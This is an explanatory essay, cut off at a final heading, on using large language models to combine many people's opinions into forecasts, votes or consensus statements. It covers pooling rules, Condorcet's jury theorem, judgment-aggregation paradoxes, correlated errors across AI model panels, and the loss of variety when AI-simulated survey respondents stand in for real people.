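# Using AI to combine many people's beliefs into a consensus, and the risk of making opinion uniform

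## What it means to combine many people's beliefs

Aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's views into one output, such as a number, a ranking, a summary or a statement. Elections do this with votes, juries with judgements of guilt, and forecasters with probabilities from several experts. Social choice theory is the general study of these procedures. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the twentieth century (*Social Choice Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

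For most of that history the inputs were votes, rankings and numbers, which are easy to count. People had to read written opinions, which limited how many could be combined. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce text, have largely removed that limit. *When Models Disagree* (2026) reports that LLMs already summarise and sort the comments that the public sends to government agencies about proposed regulations. However, the output may misstate what people think. And if much of the public forms its opinions by asking the same few systems, those opinions may grow alike. Researchers call this homogenisation, meaning a fall in the variety of views, claims or expressions across a population.

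### A town asks 1,000 residents

Suppose a town has to decide whether to close its high street to cars, and the council sends a questionnaire to 1,000 residents.

One question is how likely the shops' takings are to fall in the first year if the street closes. Residents answer with a probability between 0 and 1, and a year of closure would show whose answers were closer. Suppose 600 residents answer 0.3 and the other 400 answer 0.8.

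The council also asks residents whether the street is dangerous for people on foot and whether the ring road could carry the diverted traffic. Suppose everyone accepts that daily closure makes sense only if both answers are yes. Now 350 residents say yes to both, 330 say yes only to the danger, and 320 say yes only to the ring road. Majorities of 680 and 670 accept the two premises, yet 650 residents reject the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern in a court of three judges, where it is called the doctrinal paradox. The council can reach opposite verdicts from the same questionnaires, depending on whether it counts votes on the premises or on the conclusion.

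Residents also rank three options by preference: closing the street every day (the first choice of 350), closing it at weekends (250), and leaving it open (400). A ranking can be ill-informed, but no later event will prove it true or false, whereas the shops' accounts will show whether the forecast was right.

Last, residents answer in free text, where they can give reasons that the other answers leave out. Thirty residents write that they can reach the clinic on the high street only by car. This is a minority view, which means a view that few of the people consulted hold, or one held for reasons that few of them give. If the thirty had only ticked "leave it open", nobody could have distinguished them from the rest of the 400 who chose that answer.

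### What the council can get back

The simplest output is an average. For probabilities the standard version is linear pooling: give each person a weight *w*, with all the weights adding up to 1, and compute

*P* = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ

If each resident's answer has equal weight, the town's average is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, although no resident gave that answer. A thousand people who had no idea and all wrote 0.5 would produce the same average, so a council that sees only this number cannot tell whether residents disagree or are unsure. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, argues that averages and majority votes often leave out the differences in preference, uncertainty and reasoning that explain why people disagree.

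Which option a majority verdict picks depends on how the council counts. If it counts only first choices, leaving the street open comes top with 400. But suppose everyone who did not put weekend closure first put it second. Weekend closure then beats the open street by 600 to 400 and daily closure by 650 to 350 in head-to-head contests, although it has the fewest first choices of the three.

A map of the disagreement shows where people differ without choosing a position. On Pol.is, an online consultation platform, participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups together people who voted alike. The council might learn that the town has three camps, and which claims divide them. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this approach with systems that produce a single group statement, a short text written to express what a group can jointly endorse. The best known is the Habermas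 Machine, an LLM system that drafts such statements from individual opinions. For the town, a draft might read: "The council should close the street at weekends for a six-month trial, let patients drive to the clinic, and publish the shops' takings."

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, think the difference between the map and the statement matters a good deal. They favour AI that discovers agreement among positions people wrote themselves, and they worry that AI which generates the consensus text may replace the deliberation it should support. This worry applies fully if the council simply publishes the draft, but less if residents vote on it, because they then decide whether it represents their views.

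### Agreeing on a text and agreeing in belief

A consensus is a position that the members of a group accept, whether or not it was anyone's first choice. They may accept it for conflicting reasons. For example, a cyclist and a shopkeeper might both endorse the trial because each expects six months of figures to prove them right, though the cyclist expects takings to rise and the shopkeeper expects them to collapse.

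In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, the political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) distinguish agreement on values, on beliefs about what a policy will do, and on what to do. Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia. The group they call Pragmatists put the local community first and believed that the road served it. Optimists put the environment first and believed that the road would help it, for instance because tourism would raise concern for the forest. Both groups wanted the road kept open, despite their different priorities. Preservationists shared the Optimists' priority but believed that the road did harm, and wanted it closed.

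Law relies on agreements like the one between Pragmatists and Optimists. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how participants in legal disputes agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without taking up fundamental principles. Sunstein considers this a strength because it promotes stability and lets people who differ show each other respect. Other agreements are more grudging. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that environmentalists in mediation may accept "responsible development", though it is still not their first choice, because they expect irresponsible development otherwise.

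People can also agree on the terms of a dispute without resolving it. *Two concepts of agreement* (List, 2002) distinguishes agreement on the substance of a question from agreement at a "meta-level", and Dryzek and Niemeyer build on the idea. They retell a case from Colorado, where 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, met for months to advise the state on HIV policy. Neither camp changed its values. Their written agreement recognised that prevention had to suit a range of moral perspectives. It included both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material aimed at gay men, though each measure was still objectionable to one side. A summary reporting that the participants "agreed on moral education" would match the document but badly misrepresent those who still objected to it.

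That sort of error is false consensus, in which the output shows more agreement than the people consulted have. One safeguard is to record what kind of agreement a group reached. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists consensus, compromise and acquiescence to difference separately, and raises the question of whether the participants themselves recognise the agreement as legitimate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from the critic Volpe, that a system that optimises for consensus may work against deliberation itself, in which people reach their own views by exchanging reasons. The objection is strongest when the group doesn't need to decide anything together, unlike the town, which has to open or close its street.

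### How a language model handles the opinions

An LLM is first trained to predict the next word in a text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and at each point it assigns probabilities to the words that might come next. They then adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller body of material chosen for a task, such as sets of opinions paired with group statements that people rated highly. A prompt is an instruction that a user writes in ordinary language, and it steers the output without changing the parameters.

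A reward model produces a score, where an ordinary LLM produces text. Developers train it on people's ratings or rankings so that it can predict how people would rate something new. Chatbot companies use these scores to fine-tune their models towards answers that people like. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalised version, which takes one person's written opinion and a draft statement and predicts how much that person would agree with the draft. With it, the council could estimate all 1,000 reactions to a draft before anyone had read it. These estimates could be wrong, and Tessler and colleagues warn that they may be less accurate for people who write most naturally in non-standard English or in another language.

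A text embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a model computes for a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is near 1 for close paraphrases and much lower for unrelated texts. The council can use embeddings to sort 1,000 paragraphs into themes, or to check whether a draft is closer to the majority's paragraphs than to those of the thirty clinic patients. The measure is rough, and "The street is safe" and "the street is not safe" can score as very similar. Tessler and colleagues recommend embeddings for tracking majority and minority influence, and add that good common ground often comes from a new framing that resembles nobody's original opinion.

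None of this settles the aggregation rule, and with an LLM the rule can be written in a prompt that residents never see. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) prints a prompt that tells the model to label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, count the labels, and write a "consensus view" that follows whichever label exceeds half. If exactly half of the opinions agree and fewer than half disagree, the prompt sets the verdict to "disagree". So if 500 residents wrote in favour of closure, 300 wrote against it and 200 were unclear, the town would receive a fluent consensus view opposing closure.

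An LLM given no rule for combining opinions still combines them somehow as it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) compared this approach with merging the beliefs in a separate, explicit step and leaving only the writing to the LLM. In a single pass, some strong models, including GPT-5, could produce reasonable summaries of conflicting reviews, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. With the separate step, weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones, so prose quality was a smaller part of the problem than combining the beliefs.

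### Three tests of a trustworthy result

The council needs some way to judge the pooled answers it gets back. The obvious test is accuracy, which works for a forecast of the shops' takings but not for a ranking of the three options, because no fact makes a ranking right or wrong.

An output is faithful if it preserves who disagrees and why, which can conflict with accuracy. If 800 residents wrongly believe that the street breaks the legal limit for air pollution, the council's summary has to report that most residents believe this without stating it as fact. Faithfulness is also hard to check at scale. Tessler and colleagues note that a reader of one statement drawn from 1,000 opinions struggles to tell whether the model made some of the opinions up. *When Models Disagree* argues that the prevailing ways of evaluating LLMs cannot establish whether a summary of public comments represents what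 the public submitted. The errors probably skew against minority viewpoints, since Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that LLM summaries under-represent them.

The remaining test is whether the people the output is meant to represent can see how it was produced and get it corrected. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes that public bodies log the aggregation prompt, the model's identity, the input and the output, so that affected groups can check whether minority concerns survived. Such a log would have exposed the tie-breaking clause. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants what the reward model predicts about them, so that they can correct it. They also sketch a method that splits 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, drafts a statement for each table, and then merges the statements in stages. Each resident could then check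 her own table's statement, even if she could never audit the final text.

### Learning the truth and sharing a source

Suppose the council repeats the questionnaire a year later and finds that the two camps, which were at 0.3 and 0.8, have both moved to 0.6. The council can't tell from the answers alone whether the residents learned something about shops and traffic or all asked the same chatbot.

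Much of the case for consulting many people rests on their errors being independent. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* recounts the classic demonstration, in which Francis Galton took 784 farmers' independent guesses at the weight of an ox and found that the median beat the individual guesses. For yes-or-no questions, Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if each person is right with the same probability above one half, and their votes are independent given the truth, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If 1,000 residents are each right 55 per cent of the time and vote independently, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if they all repeat one source that is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is no more reliable than that source.

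Most real cases lie between these extremes, because people who never speak to each other may still have read the same things. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List) argues that in courtrooms and many expert panels, the most recent common cause of the votes is a shared body of evidence, not the fact itself. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independence, and which one applies depends on the causal network through which people form their opinions.

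Experiments conflict on how talking to one another affects a group's judgement. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) acknowledges that influence sometimes improves estimates and sometimes produces bias and herding. The shape of the network seems to explain part of this difference. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* (2025) describes experiments in which exchanging estimates made individuals and the group's mean more accurate when everyone had the same number of connections. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports that groups were more likely to become less accurate when a few central individuals had outsized influence. A chatbot that most of a group consults would occupy a very central position in its network.

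People who trust a shared source will hold true beliefs when it is right, but their agreement no longer provides the evidence it otherwise would. The council could not distinguish the two kinds of convergence from the narrower spread of answers alone. It would also have to check whether the residents' errors had shrunk, and whether their answers would have followed the chatbot's just as closely if it had said 0.2.

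## Choosing a rule for combining beliefs

The choice of rule depends on what kind of question people answered and where their answers came from. A rule that suits forecasts can give contradictory answers to linked yes-or-no questions. Rules that suit people with separate evidence give badly wrong results when everyone has read the same newspaper.

### Two ways to average probabilities

Take two residents who forecast whether the shops' takings will fall if the street closes. One answers 0.9 and the other 0.5. Linear pooling, the weighted average from the council's questionnaire, gives

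0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Logarithmic pooling multiplies instead of adding. For a yes-or-no question it is easiest to write in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

*O* = *O*₁^(*w*₁) × *O*₂^(*w*₂) × … × *O*ₙ^(*w*ₙ), and then *P* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

The two residents' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. With equal weights, the formula takes their geometric mean, √(9 × 1) = 3, so *P* = 3/4 = 0.75. Logarithmic pooling gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. In the extreme case, one resident who answers 0 makes the pooled answer 0, even if the other 999 answer 0.9.

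The two rules also differ in whether it matters if forecasts are combined before or after new evidence is taken into account. Suppose the council publishes a traffic study whose result is three times as likely if takings hold up as if they don't. By Bayes' rule each resident divides her odds by three, which moves the two forecasts to 0.75 and 0.25, and their average to 0.50. If the council instead averaged the old forecasts first, getting 0.70, and then updated that number, it would get 0.44. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.50 in either order. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian, and *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that logarithmic pooling has it whenever the weights add up to 1.

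A drawback of logarithmic pooling is that an event's pooled probability can depend on how finely the question divides the possibilities. Suppose both residents give a 0.5 chance that takings fall, but one gives 0.4 to "no change" and 0.1 to "rise", and the other gives the reverse. Pooling "fall" against "not fall" yields 0.5. Pooling all three outcomes yields 0.56 for "fall", because the residents' disagreement about the other two outcomes lowers the pooled probability of both. Linear pooling gives 0.5 either way. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), linear pooling is the only rule for more than two outcomes that respects unanimity and calculates each event's pooled probability using only people's probabilities for that event.

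The statistician O'Hagan and colleagues observed that no formula avoids both problems unless it copies one person's probabilities. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports this and a reply from earlier statisticians, who argued that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one. The reply seems fair for a figure that the council prints once, but less convincing if the council means to act on the figure and revise it as the shops' accounts come in.

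### When averaging throws evidence away

Three residents each answer 0.7. Both kinds of average return 0.7, and that can be far too low.

Imagine that all three began with even odds, and that each then found a different piece of evidence: one counted customers, one read about a similar town, and one asked the shopkeepers. Moving from even odds to 0.7 means that a resident's evidence was 7/3 times as likely if takings were going to fall. If the three pieces are independent once the true outcome is given, their strengths multiply. The joint odds are (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, which is a probability of about 0.93. The general rule, multiplicative pooling, is

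pooled odds = prior odds × (*O*₁ / prior odds) × … × (*O*ₙ / prior odds)

If the three had all read the same trade report, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 0.7 would be right. It would also be right if the residents knew only that takings fell in 70 per cent of such schemes, because the prior would already be 0.7. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Dietrich and List with the general result that shared information is a reason to use logarithmic pooling and private information is a reason to use multiplicative pooling.

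Multiplying is dangerous with the whole town because it treats the beliefs of a thousand neighbours as a thousand separate pieces of evidence, which nobody should believe they are. Starting from even odds, the 600 residents at 0.3 and the 400 at 0.8 would give odds of about 10²⁰ to 1 that takings will fall. If thirty residents switched from 0.8 to 0.3, the same formula would give odds of about a billion to one that takings won't fall, while the linear average would move from 0.50 to 0.485.

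In principle, the council could allow for the overlap. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes the "supra-Bayesian" approach, in which one real or imaginary individual treats everyone else's answers as data and updates on them. That individual needs a model of how each person's answers relate to the truth and to everyone else's answers. Such a model is hard to specify for three experts and infeasible for a thousand strangers without drastic simplification. The usual simplification is to estimate how strongly people's errors are correlated.

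### Condorcet's theorem and its assumptions

Majority voting is the natural rule for a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and Condorcet's jury theorem is the main argument for it. The theorem assumes that voters are equally reliable, better than chance and independent in their errors.

With three voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right if exactly two of them are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are, which has probability *p*³. The sum is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At *p* = 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.78 with three voters and 0.92 with eleven. At *p* = 0.4, the probability is 0.35 with three voters and falls as more are added.

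Voters who cast secret ballots can still lack that independence, because they share evidence, a language and habits of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* also mentions common causes such as noise and heat in the room. One fix is to assume only that votes are independent given all these common causes. But then voters also have to be better than chance whatever the common causes are, including when the evidence is misleading, which is when people tend to be wrong.

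Suppose the public evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases and misleading in the rest. Each resident is right 80 per cent of the time when it is sound but only 30 per cent of the time when it misleads, which makes any one resident right 70 per cent of the time overall. A huge electorate is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it misleads, so its accuracy levels off at 80 per cent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as a group grows, its chance of error tends to the probability that shared circumstances push individual accuracy below one half. If they never do, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

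### How many opinions a correlated group is worth

A formula from survey sampling turns correlation into a head count. If *n* answers each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Setting this equal to the variance for *m* independent answers, σ²/*m*, gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 opinions correlated at 0.3, *m* = 100 / 30.7 ≈ 3.3. Consulting 1,000 people instead of 100 would raise *m* by less than 0.1, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 opinions would be equivalent to about 91 independent ones.

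The formula measures how much the average varies, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. In the example of the misleading evidence, *r* is about 0.19, so the electorate is equivalent to at most 5.3 independent voters. If five independent voters were each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 84 per cent of the time, slightly more than the electorate's true maximum of 80 per cent.

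### Panels of AI models

Developers now apply Condorcet's reasoning to AI by putting a question to several models and taking the majority answer. They hope that models from different companies make different mistakes, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mostly discouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the larger leaderboard, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the smaller one, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing weak models with strong ones may not make errors independent.

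Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the head-count formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. It was right on 72.0 per cent of items and its best member on 71.8, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Simulated panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

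Forecasts look even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models for probabilities on 568 questions that had since been resolved, and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. However, Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 0.5 to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from the models facing the same outcomes, and the comparison with humans holds only if the human figures use the same measure on similar questions.

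Asking one model repeatedly is the weakest kind of panel. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), 28 models cast 174,384 votes on whether to approve claims, solutions to mathematics problems and computer programs. The typical correlation was close to 1 between repeated samples from one model, and about 0.6 between openly downloadable models of different families. These correlations are "latent", meaning that they are between the underlying scores that the statistical model assumes behind each vote. They are higher than correlations between the errors themselves and do not belong in the head-count formula. In Li and Hai's simplest model, if an unlimited number of judges were each right 80 per cent of the time, with a latent correlation of 0.6, the majority would still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time.

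Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *e*₁ and *e*₂, that happens at a rate of

*e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Under the formula, lowering the correlation may help little because the share also depends on each model's error rate. If two models each accept 25 per cent of false claims, the same cut in correlation lowers the share both accept from 13.0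 to 11.1 per cent. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 20 per cent lowers it to 9.8 per cent.

Pairwise correlations can also underestimate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with the 2.3 per cent expected from their pairwise correlations. No vote among their answers could have been correct on more than 94.8 per cent of the problems.

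A majority vote usually falls well short of the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

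A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Independent advisers would often disagree. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but a user would see at least two advisers on each side 61 per cent of the time.

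Voting can still help when the members are about equally good and fail on different cases. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that identified which speakers at council meetings were members of the public. They ran on the same underlying model but received different examples and context, and 24 to 30 per cent of each one's errors were unique to it. Their majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any single classifier.

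Another option is to learn from past questions when to trust which answer. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained such a rule on about 3,200 questions with known answers. It beat a majority vote of three small models by 8.1 percentage points and the best single model by 4.6. Kohli gained almost nothing by weighting judges according to their past accuracy, and Chen's attempts to predict the best model for each question also mostly failed. Kallem's rule may have done better because it used the answers themselves, including how similar they were, whereas Kohli used fixed weights and Chen's predictors used only the question. Training such a rule requires questions with known answers, which a council asking what its residents want doesn't have.

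### Answers that have to fit together

Everything so far concerns one question at a time. Linked questions raise a problem even if every voter is independent and well informed. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Under the law, she is liable if and only if the contract banned the act (*p*) and she did it (*q*).

| | *p*: the contract banned it | *q*: she did it | *p* and *q*: liable |
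|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majorities accept *p*, accept *q* and reject "*p* and *q*". This is the discursive dilemma, also called the doctrinal paradox, which the town faced with its questions about safety and the ring road.

A cleverer voting rule does not remove it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that for two or more people judging *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and their negations, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

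- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of individually consistent and complete judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the rule treats all propositions alike, so if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgements are complete, consistent and closed under logic, so it takes a side on every proposition and accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

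The case of the three judges shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges support it. Two judges support *p*, two support *q*, and two support "not both", so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "not *p*", "not *q*" and "*p* and *q*", which is also a contradiction. The argument does not assume majority voting, so changing the threshold does not help.

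A rule has to give up at least one of these conditions, and most practical rules give up systematicity. Premise-based voting decides *p* and *q* by majority and deduces the verdict from them, so the defendant is liable. Conclusion-based voting counts only the members' verdicts, so she is not liable. Premise-based voting produces reasons that a losing party can contest. Conclusion-based voting would clear this defendant even though most of the court's members rejected each possible ground for clearing her.

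Which rule is more accurate depends on which premises are true. Suppose each judge independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise. If both premises are true, premise-based voting correctly finds the defendant liable 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for conclusion-based voting. If only one is true, premise-based voting correctly clears her 83 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for conclusion-based voting. A court that fears wrongful findings of liability would therefore lean towards conclusion-based voting.

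Premise-based voting also invites misreporting. Judge 2 thinks the defendant is not liable, and could secure that verdict by falsely voting "no" on *p*. Someone also has to decide which propositions are the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* notes that the formal theory does not require a distinction between premises and conclusions. In court the law determines which propositions are premises, but in a public consultation whoever writes the questionnaire decides.

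Another escape is to give up universal domain, as List (2002) does in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. Majority voting is consistent if people can be arranged in a single line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The town fails this test because the residents who accept both claims stand between the two groups who accept only one. It would pass if the 320 who accept only the claim about the ring road accepted neither. Majorities would then accept the claim about danger, reject the claim about the ring road and reject daily closure. Nobody can impose this pattern of beliefs on a town, although discussion sometimes brings people closer to it.

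A group can also give up completeness. If the council asserted only what 70 per cent of residents accept, it would take no position on the danger, the ring road or daily closure, and would have to report that the town is divided. Belief merging instead chooses the complete and consistent position closest overall to everybody's, but it no longer decides each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone.

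### Matching the rule to the question

An average is the safe default for forecasting the shops' takings, because the council does not know how much evidence the residents share. Logarithmic pooling is better if the council plans to update the forecast with new data, and linear pooling is better if it will regroup the outcomes later. Multiplying is justified only for a few people whose evidence the council has checked and found to be separate, so it helps to ask respondents where their estimates came from.

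A majority vote suits a factual yes-or-no question, with the split published and somewhat less weight given to people who rely on the same sources. If the council must defend its decision with reasons, and the premises are matters of fact, it should announce the premises in advance and vote on them. If residents only need to decide what to do, and may accept the result for different reasons, counting their votes on the decision itself is more honest.

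The arguments about accuracy don't apply to preferences, but majority voting between two options has another justification. In a sequel to their impossibility paper, List and Pettit recall May's theorem of 1952, which shows that majority voting is the only rule that always gives an answer (possibly a tie), treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds to added support. The theorem doesn't extend to three or more options, where counting first choices and comparing options in pairs can produce different winners. In the town, weekend closure had the fewest first choices but won every head-to-head contest. Votes on draft texts have the same problem.

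An instruction to "summarise the consensus" settles none of these choices. It does not specify whether to count people or arguments, whether fifty copies of a campaign letter are fifty opinions or one, or how much agreement makes a consensus. The LLM has to settle all of this to write a summary, and the reader sees only the summary. From the town's questionnaires, it could truthfully write either that most residents think the street is dangerous and the ring road is adequate, or that most residents reject daily closure. The council can find out which rule a model tends to follow by running the same prompt on invented replies for which the rules give different results, such as the three judges' votes, or two sets of letters that differ only in whether one letter appears once or fifty times.

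## Deciding whether AI can stand in for the people consulted

All of these rules combine people's answers, which are slow and expensive to collect. A council that already uses an LLM to summarise replies could also use it to write them. The LLM might simulate 1,000 residents in an afternoon, including the kind who never return questionnaires.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, counts several startups and hundreds of research papers on "silicon sampling", which replaces survey answers with LLM answers, and is baffled by the enthusiasm. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes the promise of AI focus groups for political campaigns. In other proposals, each AI represents a real person. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) lists agents that would vote as a shareholder's proxy, attend meetings for absent colleagues or negotiate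 for someone.

### How developers build the stand-ins

A simulated respondent is an LLM asked to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. In the simplest version, a program fills in a template ("You are a 46-year-old shopkeeper who rents on the high street and has no car"), adds the survey question and records the reply. A digital twin is a simulated respondent modelled on one real person, so its prompt might contain that person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript.

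An AI delegate also represents one real person, but it acts in her name by submitting opinions, ranking drafts or voting, usually while she is doing something else. An inaccurate delegate misrepresents her, which is a different problem from the bad estimate that an inaccurate simulated respondent produces. She can, in principle, read what the delegate wrote and object.

The most encouraging result for twins comes from a study that built them from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people. The twins reached a "relative accuracy" of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. This is the share of people's answers that their twins matched, divided by the share that people repeated when asked again. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, a relative accuracy of 85 per cent means that their twins match 68 per cent of all their answers.

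*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) recounts this result, notes that the data are not public, and reports its own large test. In that test, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers and were only modestly more accurate than those of the same LLM without any personal information.

### Where the disagreement goes

Suppose 70 of 100 cyclists in the town favour closing the street, and 40 of 100 shopkeepers do. If a model gives every persona the most likely answer for someone of that description, all 100 simulated cyclists will be in favour and all 100 simulated shopkeepers against. The total in favour is nearly right, at 100 instead of 110, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to 100, and the disagreement within each group disappears. If 55 shopkeepers had been in favour, the simulation would have shown all 200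 people in favour when the real split was 125 to 75.

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) gives essentially this explanation for its finding that simulated samples leave out minority opinions. Real models are less extreme than the example but show the same problems. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Smith's companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), adds that twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

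Professional philosophers make a good test case because they disagree widely and many have published their positions. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the profiles of 277 philosophers and their answers to a 100-question survey of the profession. They gave seven models each philosopher's specialisms, interests and doctoral training, and asked for that philosopher's answers. Within a question, the real philosophers' answers had on average 1.4 to 2.4 times as much variance as the simulated ones (0.062, compared with 0.026 to 0.043, on a scale from 0 for reject to 1 for accept). On ten questions, all of one model's simulated philosophers who answered took the same position.

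The simulated views were also too tightly correlated. Six underlying dimensions accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in the real answers and 28 to 34 per cent in the simulated ones. The simulated philosophers' specialisms also predicted their opinions far too well. Among 1,785 real philosophers, the strongest correlation between any background characteristic and a position was 0.29, and in the smaller sample of 277 it was 0.57. In GPT-5.1's answers it reached 0.93, between working on the philosophy of biology and holding a biological view of personal identity. Real specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to take an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the simulations the difference averaged 69 points.

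The human data in this comparison are limited, because the 277 philosophers answered only 19 per cent of the questions and some specialisms had fewer than five members. Shi and Haupt also set the models to give their likeliest answer every time, which removes some variation by design. Adding randomness may not restore much of it. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested seven models on 100 open-ended questions and found that a more random setting and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives each barely widened the range of opinions. When Shi and Haupt fine-tuned one model on philosophers' real answers, the mismatch in the overall pattern of correlations fell by 60 per cent, but the simulated philosophers became unanimous on 15 questions.

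### As similar as another person

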